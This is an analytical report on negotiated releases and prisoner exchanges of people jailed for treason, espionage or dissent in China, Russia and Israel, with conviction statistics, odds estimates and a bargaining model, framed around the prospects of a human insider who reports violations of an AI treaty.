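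The Chinese government freed Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had written a famous wall poster calling for democracy, twice, each time at a convenient moment for itself. A court had sentenced him to 15 years in 1979, and he was released in September 1993, nine days before the International Olympic Committee voted on Beijing's bid for the 2000 Games. Beijing lost, and police detained him again the following April. He was serving a new 14-year sentence for conspiring to subvert the government when officials put him on a plane to Detroit on 16 November 1997, two weeks after President Jiang Zemin completed a state visit to the United States. Wei had spent about 18 years in custody.

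China released Wang Dan, a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, in April 1998. The United States had announced in March that it would not sponsor a resolution criticising China at the UN Commission on Human Rights, and President Bill Clinton was due in Beijing in June.

The link to a UN vote was even clearer in the case of Rebiya Kadeer, a Uyghur businesswoman. Police arrested her in August 1999 as she was on her way to meet American congressional staff. China released her on 17 March 2005. On the same day the United States said it would not seek a resolution against China at the commission's session that spring, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice arrived in Beijing three days later. Kadeer later led Uyghur exile groups. Within about two years of her release, Chinese courts had jailed two of her sons.

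The United States gave up little in these deals because China then placed a high value on American gestures. Until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Washington also reviewed the country's trade status every year, which gave Beijing a regular reason to improve its image. The UN has since replaced the commission with a body in which China has much more influence.

Beijing later became less willing to let sick prisoners leave. In 2015 a court reduced the sentence of Gao Yu, a journalist in her seventies, and allowed her to serve it outside prison, but the authorities did not let her go to Germany for treatment. The Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo received medical parole in 2017, when he had terminal liver cancer. German and American doctors who examined him said he could travel, but the government kept him in a hospital in Shenyang, where he died that July. His widow, Liu Xia, who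 had spent years under house arrest without charge, flew to Germany a year later, just after the Chinese premier visited Berlin.

### The release of Ezra Jin in 2026

The old pattern reappeared in July 2026, without the medical pretext. Ezra Jin Mingri led Zion Church, a large Protestant congregation that refused to register with the state. Police had detained him in October 2025 with 17 other church leaders. Trump raised his case in Beijing in May 2026 and said afterwards that Xi had promised to "strongly consider the pastor".

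On 3 July, after Jin had spent 266 days in custody, guards gave him new clothes and took him by train to Guangzhou airport. He thought they might be moving him to a secret prison. In a VIP room that served as a temporary court, a prosecutor said the facts of his crimes were established but that he would not be indicted, as Jin recounts in Associated Press' *From prison fears to fireworks, Chinese pastor recounts sudden release* (2026). Nobody made him confess. An American diplomat had been waiting for hours. Jin landed in Los Angeles with a one-year visa and said he did not know whether the United States had given anything in return for his release.

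Some people can still get out this way. Jin had been in custody for less than nine months and had not stood trial, so no judge had to reverse a verdict. His family already lived in the United States. The political scientist Ja Ian Chong, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Pastor's Release Signals Thaw In US-China Ties Before Trump-Xi Talks*, counted his release among the "relatively easy issues" between the two governments. But at least eight other members of Zion Church were still in detention when he left, according to a Human Rights Watch researcher in the Los Angeles Times' *Pastor freed from prison in China weeks after Trump requested his release* (2026).

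At the same meeting, Trump had asked Xi to release Jimmy Lai, a 78-year-old Hong Kong newspaper publisher and British citizen who is serving 20 years for colluding with foreign forces and for sedition. Xi said his case "would be a tough one". In November Trump conceded that Xi had "agreed to other people" but not to Lai, and spoke of a "great level of hatred" towards him, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump casts doubt on Jimmy Lai's release ahead of Xi meeting*. Lai's offence was largely asking foreign governments to put pressure on his own. Prosecutors could describe a report to an AI inspectorate in similar terms.

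### Chinese citizens convicted over secrets

No Chinese citizen convicted of espionage or of leaking state secrets is known to have left China in a prisoner exchange. A secret handover is possible, because neither side would have a reason to announce one. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012, and no survivor is known to have been included in a later exchange. American intelligence worked hard to recover its agents from Russia and Cuba, so the absence of its Chinese sources from the 2024 list suggests that Beijing would not discuss them or that few were still alive.

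At least three citizens convicted of such offences left prison through negotiated releases. In July 2001 a Beijing court sentenced Gao Zhan, a sociologist at American University in Washington, and Qin Guangguang, who worked for an American medical company, to ten years each for spying for Taiwan. Both were Chinese citizens with permanent residence in the United States. They received medical parole two days later, just before Secretary of State Colin Powell arrived in Beijing. Kadeer counts as the third because she was convicted of sending intelligence abroad. The material was mainly newspapers she had posted to her husband in the United States.

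None of the three was an insider like an engineer with a security clearance. Kadeer's newspapers were on public sale, and Gao and Qin lived abroad. All three had family or a home in the country that asked for their release. The court seems to have convicted Gao and Qin so that the government could release them without admitting a mistake. A conviction under the secrecy laws did not by itself prevent release in the early 2000s, but no comparable case is known from the past twenty years.

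### Death sentences

On 23 November 2026 a publisher linked to China's state secrets administration announced that a court had sentenced a central government official, identified only by his surname, Ma, to death for espionage. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : un fonctionnaire condamné à mort pour avoir livré des secrets d'État* (2026), he gave a foreign service more than 100 pieces of information, 35 of them state secrets, and received over a million yuan (about $150,000). He began by handing an internal staff directory to a foreigner who said he wanted to learn Chinese. A second foreign agent then threatened to expose him unless he signed up.

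Two earlier cases also ended in death sentences. In November 2024 the Ministry of State Security announced the sentence of a man surnamed Zhang, who had held a post at a state agency with access to highly classified material. In March 2025 it announced the sentence of Liu, a former assistant engineer at a research institute. Angry at being passed over for promotion, Liu had copied classified files before resigning, and he later sold some to a foreign intelligence agency to pay his debts. People's Daily's *Researcher sentenced to death for selling state secrets after resignation* adds that the agency paid him very little and then cut off contact, so he had little reason to expect it to bargain for his life.

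If the official accounts are true, two of the three men took money, and Zhang at least worked with a foreign intelligence service. Their cases do not show how a court would treat an unpaid engineer who reported a treaty violation to an international body. But the engineer's job and the kind of files involved would be much like Liu's, and prosecutors would decide in private whether to call the recipient a spy agency.

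A death sentence does not always rule out an exchange. Swidan was under a death sentence when China released him in 2024, and Rico Krieger was under one in Belarus until days before he flew out through Ankara. Both were foreigners whose governments knew where they were. China often imposes death sentences with a two-year reprieve, after which they normally become life imprisonment. The Independent's *Chinese engineer sentenced to death for leaking state secrets* mentions the one given in 2024 to Yang Hengjun, an Australian writer convicted of espionage. The reports on Zhang, Liu and Ma mention no reprieve.

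Execution rules out an exchange, and outsiders may learn of it too late. Associated Press' *China sentences an official to death for spying and leaking national secrets* (2026) notes that the announcement about Ma omitted when the court had sentenced him and whether he was still alive, so a foreign government could not tell from it whether it was too late to ask for him. Even an early and public appeal may fail. In 2008 China executed Wo Weihan, a biomedical scientist convicted of spying for Taiwan, although his daughters were Austrian citizens and Austria and the European Union had asked for mercy.

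### How China differs from Russia

All four treason prisoners freed by Russia in August 2024 had a second passport. China does not recognise dual nationality, and a citizen who settles abroad and takes another nationality loses the Chinese one. Li, Leung and Chen were therefore foreigners under Chinese law, and their embassy could visit them, which would not be true of most insiders.

The rule can also work against people with foreign passports. Beijing treats Lai as a Chinese citizen. In 2020 a court sentenced the bookseller Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, to ten years for providing intelligence overseas, and said Gui had applied to restore his Chinese nationality. Sweden continued to regard him as its citizen, but its diplomats had no access to him. So a government planning to rescue an AI treaty reporter could not rely on giving the prisoner a passport.

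Russia and China both try these cases in closed court, but Russian lawyers and rights groups can still count the convictions and name some of the prisoners. In China the public usually learns of a case only when the security ministry or a related body announces it, often giving only a surname. The families of Chinese prisoners also have fewer ways to campaign, unless they live abroad like Jin's daughter, who testified to Congress about her father's church.

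The security ministry chooses its cases to frighten other officials. It has spread its warnings through social media, films and comics, while the CIA has been posting recruitment videos in Mandarin. Letting a convicted official fly to America would help the CIA recruit more than those videos do. Russia faces the same problem but has sometimes released such prisoners to get its own people back. China's leaders have not yet made such a trade for an official who leaked secrets, at least not publicly.

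China may also have had fewer occasions to trade its own jailed citizens. Western countries have jailed people for working for China, but few were career officers whom Beijing badly wanted back, and many were citizens of the country they spied on. Beijing was willing to trade for Xu Yanjun but has not publicly acknowledged him as an intelligence officer, whereas the Kremlin acknowledged Vadim Krasikov once he was home. If Western police caught more officers like Xu, Washington would have more to offer, but so far China has used such deals to return Americans.

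## How likely a treason prisoner is to be exchanged

Chinese secrecy makes it impossible to estimate a treason prisoner's chance of getting out, but Russian conviction counts allow a rough estimate. From the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 to the end of September 2026, Russian courts convicted about 1,500 people of treason, espionage and related offences. In the same period, Russia is known to have handed five treason prisoners to Western governments: the four freed at Ankara and Ksenia Karelina.

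### Convictions by year

The Judicial Department of Russia's Supreme Court compiles official statistics. Department One (*Pervy Otdel*), a legal aid group, makes its own count with Parubets Analytics, mainly from court websites.

The official figures for 2020 and 2021 in the table come from Re: Russia (2024), an analysis site, and those for 2022 and 2023 from TASS's *Number of people convicted of high treason in Russia last year revealed* (2024). The 2024 figures are in IStories' *How and for What Russians Are Judged in 2024* (2025), and the 2025 figures are in The Insider's *Russia’s Supreme Court reports 460% increase in treason convictions over two years* (2026). Department One's latest totals for 2024 and 2025 come from NeMoskva (2026), and its latest total for 2026 comes from a report by The Moscow Times' Russian service. Its figure of about 175 for 2022 and 2023 was calculated from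 EUAA, which cites 536 convictions between the invasion and December 2024, about 360 of them in 2024. A dash means there is no figure.

| Year | Official: treason | Official: espionage | Official: confidential cooperation | Department One: all these offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 14 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 16 | 1 | – | About 175 for 2022 and 2023 together |
| 2023 | 39 | 9 | 2 | Included above |
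| 2024 | 145 | 23 | 21 | At least 385 |
| 2025 | 219 | 14 | 29 | 478 |
| January–September 2026 | – | – | – | 487 |

Both counts rise steeply. Department One found 170 convictions from 1997 to 2021, fewer than the 203 people convicted between July and September 2026.

For 2025, however, Department One's total is almost twice the official total of 262. Part of the gap arises because Department One includes courts in the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies. The New Times' *In Russia, 115 people were convicted of treason in half a year* (2025) explains that the official data leave these courts out. Combined charges may also contribute. In 2025 at least 166 people faced terrorism charges alongside treason, and the official tables would miss some of them if they listed each person only under the most serious crime.

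Ivan Pavlov, who founded Department One, suspects deliberate undercounting. He told The Insider that someone in the presidential administration probably decided that so many convictions for crimes against the state made the state look bad, and had the figures cut by about half. He offered this as a guess, saying he had no other explanation. His guess is hard to test because the Judicial Department has removed its court statistics from public view.

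Department One's figures are minimums. It raised its total for 2025 from 468 to 478 as more cases came to light. Its first count for 2023 recorded only 37 sentences, for treason and confidential cooperation. Its researchers warn that the true number may be higher because much of the information about these trials is secret, according to RFE/RL (2026).

### Working out the odds

Four of the five treason prisoners whom Western governments got out had been convicted: Vladimir Kara-Murza, Kevin Lik, Demuri Voronin and Karelina. The fifth, German Moyzhes, had not stood trial, so he does not belong in a calculation based on convictions.

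The estimated chance of being exchanged depends heavily on which prisoners are counted. Department One's yearly figures add up to about 1,500 people, but many were Ukrainian citizens, whom Ukraine tries to recover through separate exchanges. According to Meduza's *A grim new record* (2025), Ukrainians made up 564 of the 1,627 known defendants by December 2025, or about a third. Subtracting a third from Department One's total leaves about 1,000 people. Official statistics show only 419 treason convictions from 2022 to 2025.

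Recent convicts have also had little time to be exchanged. Karelina was the last of the four to be convicted, in August 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly 800 Russians charged with treason since start of war in Ukraine* (2024). So it makes sense to look separately at people convicted by the end of that year. There were 536 of them, or about 360 excluding Ukrainians, if a third were Ukrainian.

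| People convicted | Number | Freed to Western states | Share freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All related offences, February 2022 to September 2026 | About 1,500 | 4 | 0.3% |
| The same, without Ukrainian citizens | About 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Treason only, official statistics, 2022 to 2025 | 419 | 4 | 1.0% |
| All related offences to December 2024, without Ukrainian citizens | About 360 | 4 | 1.1% |

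Between about one in 375 and one in 90 of these convicts have gone to the West in an exchange. Counting Moyzhes would raise the highest estimate to about one in 70.

All four had a second passport, so every row would show zero for people with only Russian citizenship. The number of dual nationals among the convicts is unknown but probably small, so excluding them would barely change the totals.

Prisoners may have some chance of release even if none has been released so far. When an event has not happened in a given number of cases, statisticians often divide three by that number to estimate the highest rate that would still fit the record. This gives 0.3% for 1,000 prisoners and 0.8% for the group of 360. If each of the 1,000 had a 0.3% chance of release, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no releases. The rule assumes that releases are independent, but governments tend to free people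 in batches, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### The chance over a whole sentence

These shares understate a prisoner's chance of eventually being exchanged. Almost two-thirds of the 1,500 were convicted after the start of 2025, and the average treason sentence that year was 15 years. Igor Sutyagin waited more than ten years for his exchange.

Counting years in prison instead of prisoners is one way to allow for this. If convictions were spread evenly within each period, the 1,500 prisoners had spent a total of about 2,200 years in prison from conviction to the end of September 2026. Subtracting a third for Ukrainian citizens leaves about 1,500 prisoner-years. Four releases in 1,500 prisoner-years is a rate of about 0.27% a year, or 4% over a 15-year sentence.

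No prisoners with only one passport were released in roughly 1,500 prisoner-years. Dividing three by 1,500 gives an upper limit of 0.2% a year on their chance of exchange, or 3% over 15 years, if conditions stay as they have been since 2022.

The share exchanged was similar before the invasion. Of the 170 people convicted from 1997 to 2021, three (1.8%) left in the Vienna exchange: Sutyagin, Sergei Skripal and Alexander Zaporozhsky. Without that exchange, the figure would probably have been close to zero.

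Another exchange as broad as Ankara's might include several treason prisoners at once. But convictions are growing much faster than exchanges, and about 240 more cases were before the courts in September 2026, according to The Insider. Unless Western governments find more people to trade, each prisoner's chance of being exchanged will fall.

Treason prisoners may be more likely to die in custody than to be exchanged. In 2025 Russia handed one treason prisoner to the West, and Meduza reports that three people convicted on treason or espionage charges died in custody.

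### How few of the convicts are insiders

Most people in these counts have little in common with an AI treaty reporter. Only 4% of those charged previously had access to secret documents, according to Interia's *Rekordowe czystki w Rosji. Analitycy wskazują, co dzieje się na ulicach* (2026), a Polish summary of Department One's findings. Most new cases since 2023 came from provocations, in which FSB officers posed online as members of units fighting for Ukraine. According to EUAA, Department One found that 59% of treason cases up to the end of 2024 involved "siding with an enemy", such as trying to join the Ukrainian army or setting fire to a recruitment office.

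Western governments have little reason to ask for most of these people. They would have more reason to ask for an engineer who had exposed a treaty violation, so the average could understate such a person's chances of being exchanged. It could also overstate them, because a state is reluctant to release someone who knows its secrets. The Soviet government gave that reason for refusing to let Andrei Sakharov leave the country.

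The Russian figures cannot show which effect is stronger. If 4% of the 1,500 convicts had access to secrets, about 60 did, and none of the four convicts freed to the West is known to be among them. Even if none of the 60 was freed, the chance of release could still have been as high as 5%.

Courts are also making it harder to ask for prisoners by name. They hid the defendant's identity in 82.3% of cases in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72.8% in the first. Researchers can still often work out who a prisoner is, and NeMoskva reports that they identified 383 of the 478 people convicted in 2025. But trials now last less than two months on average, down from more than six before 2022, so the verdict may come before anyone abroad has noticed the case.

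Publicity may also lead to a longer sentence, though before the invasion it sometimes helped the defence. Re: Russia cites Gennady Kravtsov, who was convicted for sending his CV to Sweden and whose sentence an appeal court cut from 14 years to six. By 2024, according to the site, defendants who confessed, accepted a state-appointed lawyer and kept quiet seemed to get shorter sentences, while well-known defendants got conspicuously harsh ones. Kara-Murza got 25 years and the journalist Ivan Safronov 22, and their fame later helped only Kara-Murza onto the Ankara list. A family that campaigns for an exchange may therefore be accepting a longer sentence in return for a small chance of early release.

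### No scientist since Sutyagin

No Russian scientist convicted of treason is known to have been freed in an exchange since Sutyagin in 2010. Valentin Danilov, the physicist named with Sutyagin in the 2007 appeals to Putin, was paroled in 2012.

There have been many candidates for exchange. Hypersonic technology cases alone have had more than a dozen defendants, according to Memorial. The FSB began these cases with researchers who had worked on Transhyberian, a joint project with the von Karman Institute in Belgium that ran from 2011 to 2013. Some of the accused were thus in trouble over work with a Western partner, which gave Western governments an obvious link to them. Neither Belgium nor any other government is known to have obtained the release of any of them.

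Several things probably make an exchange less likely for these scientists. They worked on weapons technology that Putin boasts about, so Russia has an unusually strong reason to keep them at home. Few are known abroad outside their own field. Families may also prefer to wait for parole. Valery Golubkin, a physicist in his seventies, was sentenced to 12 years, and The Independent's *Scientists, a journalist and even a bakery worker are among those convicted* reports that his daughter hoped for parole after two-thirds of the sentence. He would then serve eight years, less than Sutyagin served before his exchange, and would not have to leave Russia.

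### Exchanges with Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have exchanged thousands of prisoners since 2022, mostly soldiers but also some civilians. These exchanges do not belong in the odds above, because Ukraine is recovering its own people and holds many captured Russians to trade for them.

It is hard, however, to separate Ukrainian captives from Russian treason prisoners in the conviction figures. The Insider's *Russian courts hand down record number of treason and espionage verdicts* (2026) reports that 26 of the 110 people convicted in the first quarter of 2026 were Ukrainian citizens. Only 11 of the 110 were convicted of an offence other than treason, so at least 15 of the Ukrainians must have been convicted of treason, which only Russian citizens can commit under Russian law. These Ukrainians, whom Ukraine sees as hostages, presumably lived in occupied territory and had taken Russian passports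 or had them imposed.

Ukraine has recovered at least one prisoner in a similar position. Nariman Dzhelyal, a Crimean Tatar leader, came home in June 2024 after a Russian-controlled court had sentenced him to 17 years. Russia claims Crimeans as its citizens, but the court convicted Dzhelyal of sabotage rather than treason. It is unclear whether Russia has ever sent Ukraine a Russian citizen jailed for treason, because the two governments do not publish full lists of the people they exchange and the charges against them. A Russian without Ukrainian citizenship would have a weak claim on a government still trying to bring home its own soldiers.

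The best-known treason prisoner in these exchanges is Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician and friend of Putin's. He was facing treason charges when Ukrainian officers recaptured him in April 2022 after he escaped from house arrest. That September, Ukraine sent him to Russia in exchange for 200 Ukrainian fighters. He had spent about five months in custody, much less than most of the treason prisoners in other exchanges. A prisoner can evidently leave quickly when another country's leader badly wants him and has many people to trade.

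### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu had no such backer. He is probably the closest historical parallel to an AI treaty reporter, because he was an insider who revealed a secret weapons programme out of conviction. He worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona and secretly photographed parts of the site before he left in 1985. The Sunday Times in London published his account on 5 October 1986. Nuclear experts the paper consulted concluded that Israel might have made 100 to 200 warheads.

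By then, Vanunu was already a prisoner. An agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had posed as an American tourist and persuaded him to fly with her to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. In 1988 a court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial and sentenced him to 18 years. He served the full sentence, including more than 11 years in solitary confinement, and left prison in April 2004.

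He had support. Amnesty International condemned his solitary confinement, and campaigners repeatedly nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. An American couple adopted him as an adult, hoping to get him American citizenship, but the adoption did not give him a passport. Israel was also willing to trade prisoners. In 1985 it had released 1,150 people to recover three captured soldiers.

Norway had a more direct interest in Vanunu's disclosure than any other government. In 1959 it had agreed to sell Israel about 20 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors need, on condition that Israel used it only for peaceful purposes and allowed inspections. Vanunu's account suggested that Israel had broken this promise. Norway asked for an inspection in 1987, Israel refused, and in 1990 the two governments agreed that Israel would return about half the heavy water. Norway is not known to have asked for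 Vanunu as part of the settlement.

Norway had several reasons not to seek Vanunu's release. It held no Israeli prisoner it could offer. It had convicted five people over a killing by Israeli agents in Lillehammer in 1973, but had freed them all by 1975. It also valued its friendship with Israel and wanted to mediate in the Middle East. When Vanunu applied for asylum in 2004, the government turned him down, and papers released later showed that it had worried about appearing hostile to Israel. Norway also didn't need Vanunu himself to pursue the heavy water, because his evidence had already been published. Someone who reported violations of an AI treaty could likewise no longer be needed once inspectors had the records.

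The United States did have a prisoner it could have traded for Vanunu. Jonathan Pollard, an American navy analyst who had spied for Israel, was in prison from 1985 to 2015, and Israeli leaders asked for his release many times. Yet the United States is not known to have offered the exchange. Since 1969 American presidents had tolerated Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons as long as Israel kept quiet about them. Vanunu had embarrassed both governments, and asking for him would have drawn more attention to the arrangement. Israel had also never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no treaty inspectors had a duty to take up his case.

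After Vanunu left prison, the Israeli authorities barred him from going abroad and from speaking to foreigners without permission, saying he still knew secrets. He said he had nothing left to reveal. In 2010 he went back to prison for almost three months for breaking the rules on contact with foreigners. He married a Norwegian theologian in 2015, and Norway later agreed to let him join her, but Israel would not let him go. Israel was still renewing the restrictions in the early 2020s, and he is not known to have left the country since.

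## What decides a release, and whether exchanges encourage arrests

No government is known to have offered Israel anything for Mordechai Vanunu, and he served his full sentence. The table compares his case with the main negotiated releases of people jailed in their own countries. It includes two treaty monitors, Ginzburg and Orlov, who were not jailed for treason. A dash marks missing information.

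| Prisoner and year of release | Type | Second passport | Time in custody | What the jailing state got | Admission demanded | Right to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germans, 1963–89 | Mostly people who had tried to flee | Right to a West German one | Often under 2 years, longer for spies | Goods | – | Many stayed in the early years |
| Ginzburg, 1979 | Treaty monitor | None known | Just over 2 years | Two agents, for five prisoners | None known | Lost citizenship |
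| Shcharansky, 1986 | Treaty monitor | Israeli | Almost 9 years | Five agents, for four prisoners | None known | – |
| Orlov, 1986 | Treaty monitor | None known | Nearly 10 years, partly in exile | One agent and a summit | None known | Lost citizenship, later visited on a visa |
| Gao and Qin, 2001 | Convicted of spying for Taiwan | None known, US residents | Under 1 year | Goodwill before an American visit | – | Sentence still running |
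| Kadeer, 2005 | Sent newspapers abroad | None known | 5 years 7 months | No US resolution at the UN | – | – |
| Vanunu, 2004 | Insider | None known | 18 years | Nothing | – | May not leave Israel |
| Skripal and Zaporozhsky, 2010 | Agents | None known | About 6 and 9 years | Ten agents, for four prisoners | Yes | – |
| Sutyagin, 2010 | Researcher using open sources | None known | 10 years 8 months | Same deal | Yes, signed | Promised, but he feared arrest |
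| Sarraff, 2014 | Agent | None known | About 20 years | Three agents | – | – |
| Medvedchuk, 2022 | Politician close to Putin | – | About 5 months | 200 captured fighters | – | – |
| Kara-Murza, 2024 | Opposition politician | British | 2 years 3 months | Krasikov and seven others, for 16 prisoners | Yes, refused | Legal but risky |
| Voronin, 2024 | Consultant accused of passing secrets | German | At least 1 year 4 months | Same deal | – | Legal but risky |
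| Lik, 2024 | Teenager accused of photographing military sites | German | 1 year 5 months | Same deal | – | Legal but risky |
| Moyzhes, 2024 | Lawyer | German | Over 2 months | Same deal | – | Legal but risky |
| Karelina, 2025 | Donor to a charity | American | 1 year 2 months | One accused smuggler | – | – |
| Aliaksandrau, 2026 | Journalist | None known | 5 years 8 months | Sanctions relief, for 25 prisoners | – | Taken to Lithuania |

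Governments usually released prisoners in exchange for other prisoners. The exceptions were East Germany, which wanted goods; Belarus, which wanted sanctions relief; and China, which released its own citizens when it wanted a favour from Washington.

Prisoners with a second passport usually wait only a short time for release. Four of the five dual nationals whom Russia released in 2024 and 2025 had spent at most two years and three months in custody. Voronin probably waited longer than the table shows, because his figure counts only from his sentencing. Among those without a second passport, only Ginzburg, Gao and Qin are known to have left in under five years, and Gao and Qin were American residents. But the passport may not be the only reason for the short waits, because Russia was collecting prisoners to trade when it held the five dual nationals. Shcharansky was held for almost nine years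 despite his Israeli citizenship.

A prisoner's offence is a poor guide to how long they waited for release. The agents waited about six to twenty years, and the treaty monitors two to ten. The table shows demands for an admission of guilt only in the Russian pardons, though most entries in that column are blank. These demands are evidently negotiable, since Kara-Murza refused to admit guilt and was released anyway.

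Americans held abroad tend to get out sooner than most people in the table. Half of the 34 Americans freed in 2025 had been captive for less than nine months, according to *Bringing Americans Home* (Richards, 2026), a yearly count by the James W. Foley Legacy Foundation. The count includes hostages of armed groups and people the foundation considers wrongfully detained by a state. Like the table, the nine-month figure understates the wait because it covers only people who got out. The 40 Americans still captive at the end of 2025 had been held for an average of 5.9 years.

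### A simple model of the bargain

The first of two conditions for a release is that the jailing state must gain more than it loses. It gains the prisoners it receives in return and anything else the other side offers. It also sheds the burden of holding the prisoner, which is mostly political: bad publicity, sanctions and awkward summits. It loses the prisoner's deterrence value and risks the harm the prisoner could still do by talking. The least it will accept in exchange is therefore the deterrence value plus the harm from talking, minus the burden of holding the prisoner.

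The other government will agree to an exchange only if it values the prisoner's release more than the concession it must make plus the harm from any future arrests the exchange would encourage. A deal is possible only if the jailing state will accept a concession within that limit.

The numbers in the next table are invented to illustrate the reasoning. The initial assumption is that a concession harms the giver as much as it benefits the receiver.

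| | Foreign journalist | Agent | AI treaty reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence value | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Harm from talking | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Cost of holding | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| **Lowest price accepted** | **5** | **45** | **80** |
| Worth to the other government | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| Cost of future arrests | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| **Highest price offered** | **40** | **65** | **35** |
| Result | Deal between 5 and 40 | Deal between 45 and 65 | No deal |

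The jailing state would release the journalist in return for something worth 5, but it can hold out for almost 40. The difference is what it gains from the arrest, and it gains this only because another government is willing to trade for the journalist. The jailing state demands more for the agent, but an intelligence service that needs to recruit others will agree. For the AI treaty reporter, the two governments' terms are 45 apart.

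That gap can close if a concession is worth much more to one side than to the other. Suppose the other government has caught a spy whom the jailing state values at 85, and the other government would lose only 30 by giving the spy up. Both conditions then hold, and the reporter goes free. The Vienna exchange of 2010 worked roughly like this, because the ten Russian agents were of little further use to the United States once it had exposed them.

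Money can work the same way. The political scientist Danielle Gilbert observes in CSIS's *Biden's Hostage Diplomacy, Explained* (2023) that the concessions in the Biden administration's first 35 recoveries returned people or money that originally belonged to the adversary. To free five Americans in 2023, for example, the administration let Iran use, for humanitarian purposes, $6 billion of its own oil revenue that had been stuck in South Korean accounts. It also granted clemency to five Iranians, only two of whom reportedly chose to return to Iran.

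The jailing state may also demand less as time passes. If the reporter's deterrence value fell to 25 after ten years and the harm from talking fell to 5, the jailing state would accept 20, which the other government could offer. This would help explain why several people in the table left only after most of a decade. Vanunu's case shows that a state may not lower its demands, since Israel was still treating him as a danger long after it had released him.

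The model leaves out disagreements within a government, such as those that delayed Germany's decision on Krasikov. It also treats each side's limit as fixed and known, although negotiators spend much of their time hiding their own limits and guessing the other side's.

### Do concessions lead to more arrests?

The harm from future arrests is the hardest number in the model to estimate. After the Ankara exchange, The Japan Times (2024) quoted Adam Hickey, a former national security official at the US Justice Department, on the trend towards such trades: "I don't see how this doesn't lead to an escalation or increase". His reasoning is plausible, but most of the statistical evidence concerns terrorists.

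In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions to kidnappers, and used a statistical model to look for dates when the underlying rate of kidnapping changed. They estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013, the estimated increase was 26% to 57%.

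The effect has the same direction in both periods, which supports the case against paying, but its size is less certain. Governments do not make concessions at random. A war that puts more foreigners within reach of kidnappers could also lead to more negotiations, so kidnappings and concessions might rise together even if neither caused the other.

Refusing to make concessions can also harm hostages. The American Security Project's *Hostage Diplomacy* cites a finding about people whom terrorists, militants or pirates seized from 2001 to 2016. Americans among them died in captivity or were never freed at over twice the rate of other hostages. The paper attributes the lack of leverage in these cases to the American policy of making no concessions to terrorist groups.

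It is unclear how far any of this applies to governments. A state already has police, courts and prisons, so an arrest takes almost no extra effort, and concessions could encourage states more than they encourage kidnappers. But a state could also lose trade and diplomatic relations, which could make the effect smaller. Gilbert writes that researchers do not know whether concessions encourage governments to take hostages, and that there are too few cases to identify causes. She adds that refusing to consider concessions has never stopped hostage-taking.

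Venezuela looks like the best evidence that exchanges encourage arrests. By the end of 2023 the Biden administration had brought home every American wrongfully detained there. Between August 2024 and January 2025 Nicolás Maduro's government seized 16 more, according to Richards. American negotiators got them out during 2025, and by the end of the year the press was reporting further arrests. Maduro may have learned from the earlier deals that Americans were worth holding. But the new arrests also followed a July 2024 election that many observers thought he had stolen, and he would have wanted leverage over Washington then in any case. In January 2026 the United States captured Maduro, a step no government could take against the leader of Russia or China without risking nuclear war. At least four Americans reportedly went free in the following weeks.

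Worldwide, the foundation first counted 14 new cases for 2025, double its first count of seven for 2024. More captive Americans came home in 2025 than in any of the previous 21 years. The foundation learns of many cases late and has since raised its 2024 count to 27, so it would be misleading to compare that revised count with the first count for 2025 and conclude that new cases fell as releases rose. Over the longer run, both new wrongful detentions and releases have risen, but Richards warns that better tracking may explain part of the increase.

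Russian arrests do not consistently follow concessions either. FPRI's *Prisoner Exchanges and Hostage Diplomacy in US Foreign Policy* (2024) dates the charges against Paul Whelan to 2018 and the detention of Trevor Reed, a former US marine, to 2019, both before the exchanges of 2022. Evan Gershkovich was arrested a few months after the last of those exchanges, and Stanovaya thinks that Russia's detention of Brittney Griner had been a gamble that paid off. But she also says the Kremlin believed that Washington was hunting down Russians and decided to respond by taking hostages. American arrests, as well as American concessions, may therefore have led to Russian arrests.

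This second motive is a problem for governments that want more prisoners to trade. In *A New Approach to Hostage Diplomacy*, Teleky (2024) proposes that after a wrongful detention the Justice Department should arrest foreigners in the United States who are actually breaking the law, ideally intelligence operatives. Teleky cites a Wall Street Journal finding that Chinese nationals had entered or tried to enter American military bases without permission in more than 100 recent cases, few of which led to prosecution. More arrests would give American negotiators more prisoners to exchange, but if Stanovaya is right about the Kremlin, they could also lead it to arrest more Americans.

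People also disagree about how quickly governments should make a deal. Kylie Moore-Gilbert, an Australian academic who spent more than two years in prison in Iran, argues in Times Higher Education's *Don't 'faff' in wrongful imprisonment cases, says former detainee* (2025) that governments should make a deal quickly instead of reaching the same one years later. Her example is Cecilia Sala, an Italian journalist whom Iran released in an exchange three weeks after detaining her. A quick deal means the captor doesn't have to hold the prisoner for long, which might make the next arrest more attractive. But a government that will eventually make a deal gains little by waiting, unless the captor lowers its demands.

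Moore-Gilbert also offers an explanation for the rise in state hostage-taking that does not depend on concessions. In *Hostage-taking by rogue states is on the rise* (Moore-Gilbert, 2026), she blames the breakdown of international rules for emboldening these states. According to Times Higher Education's *Hostage diplomacy 'warrants academic study' as risks increase* (2026), she and Dara Conduit argue that a lack of information, and even of a definition, is holding back research.

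How researchers define a state hostage affects any test of whether concessions cause arrests. *Hostage taking or hostage making?* (2026), an academic article, argues that outsiders can be sure someone was a state hostage only after seeing how the case ended. That is reasonable given the secrecy, but if researchers count someone as a hostage only after a deal, the number of hostages will rise with the number of deals, whether or not deals encourage arrests.

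### Why a treaty reporter is a different problem

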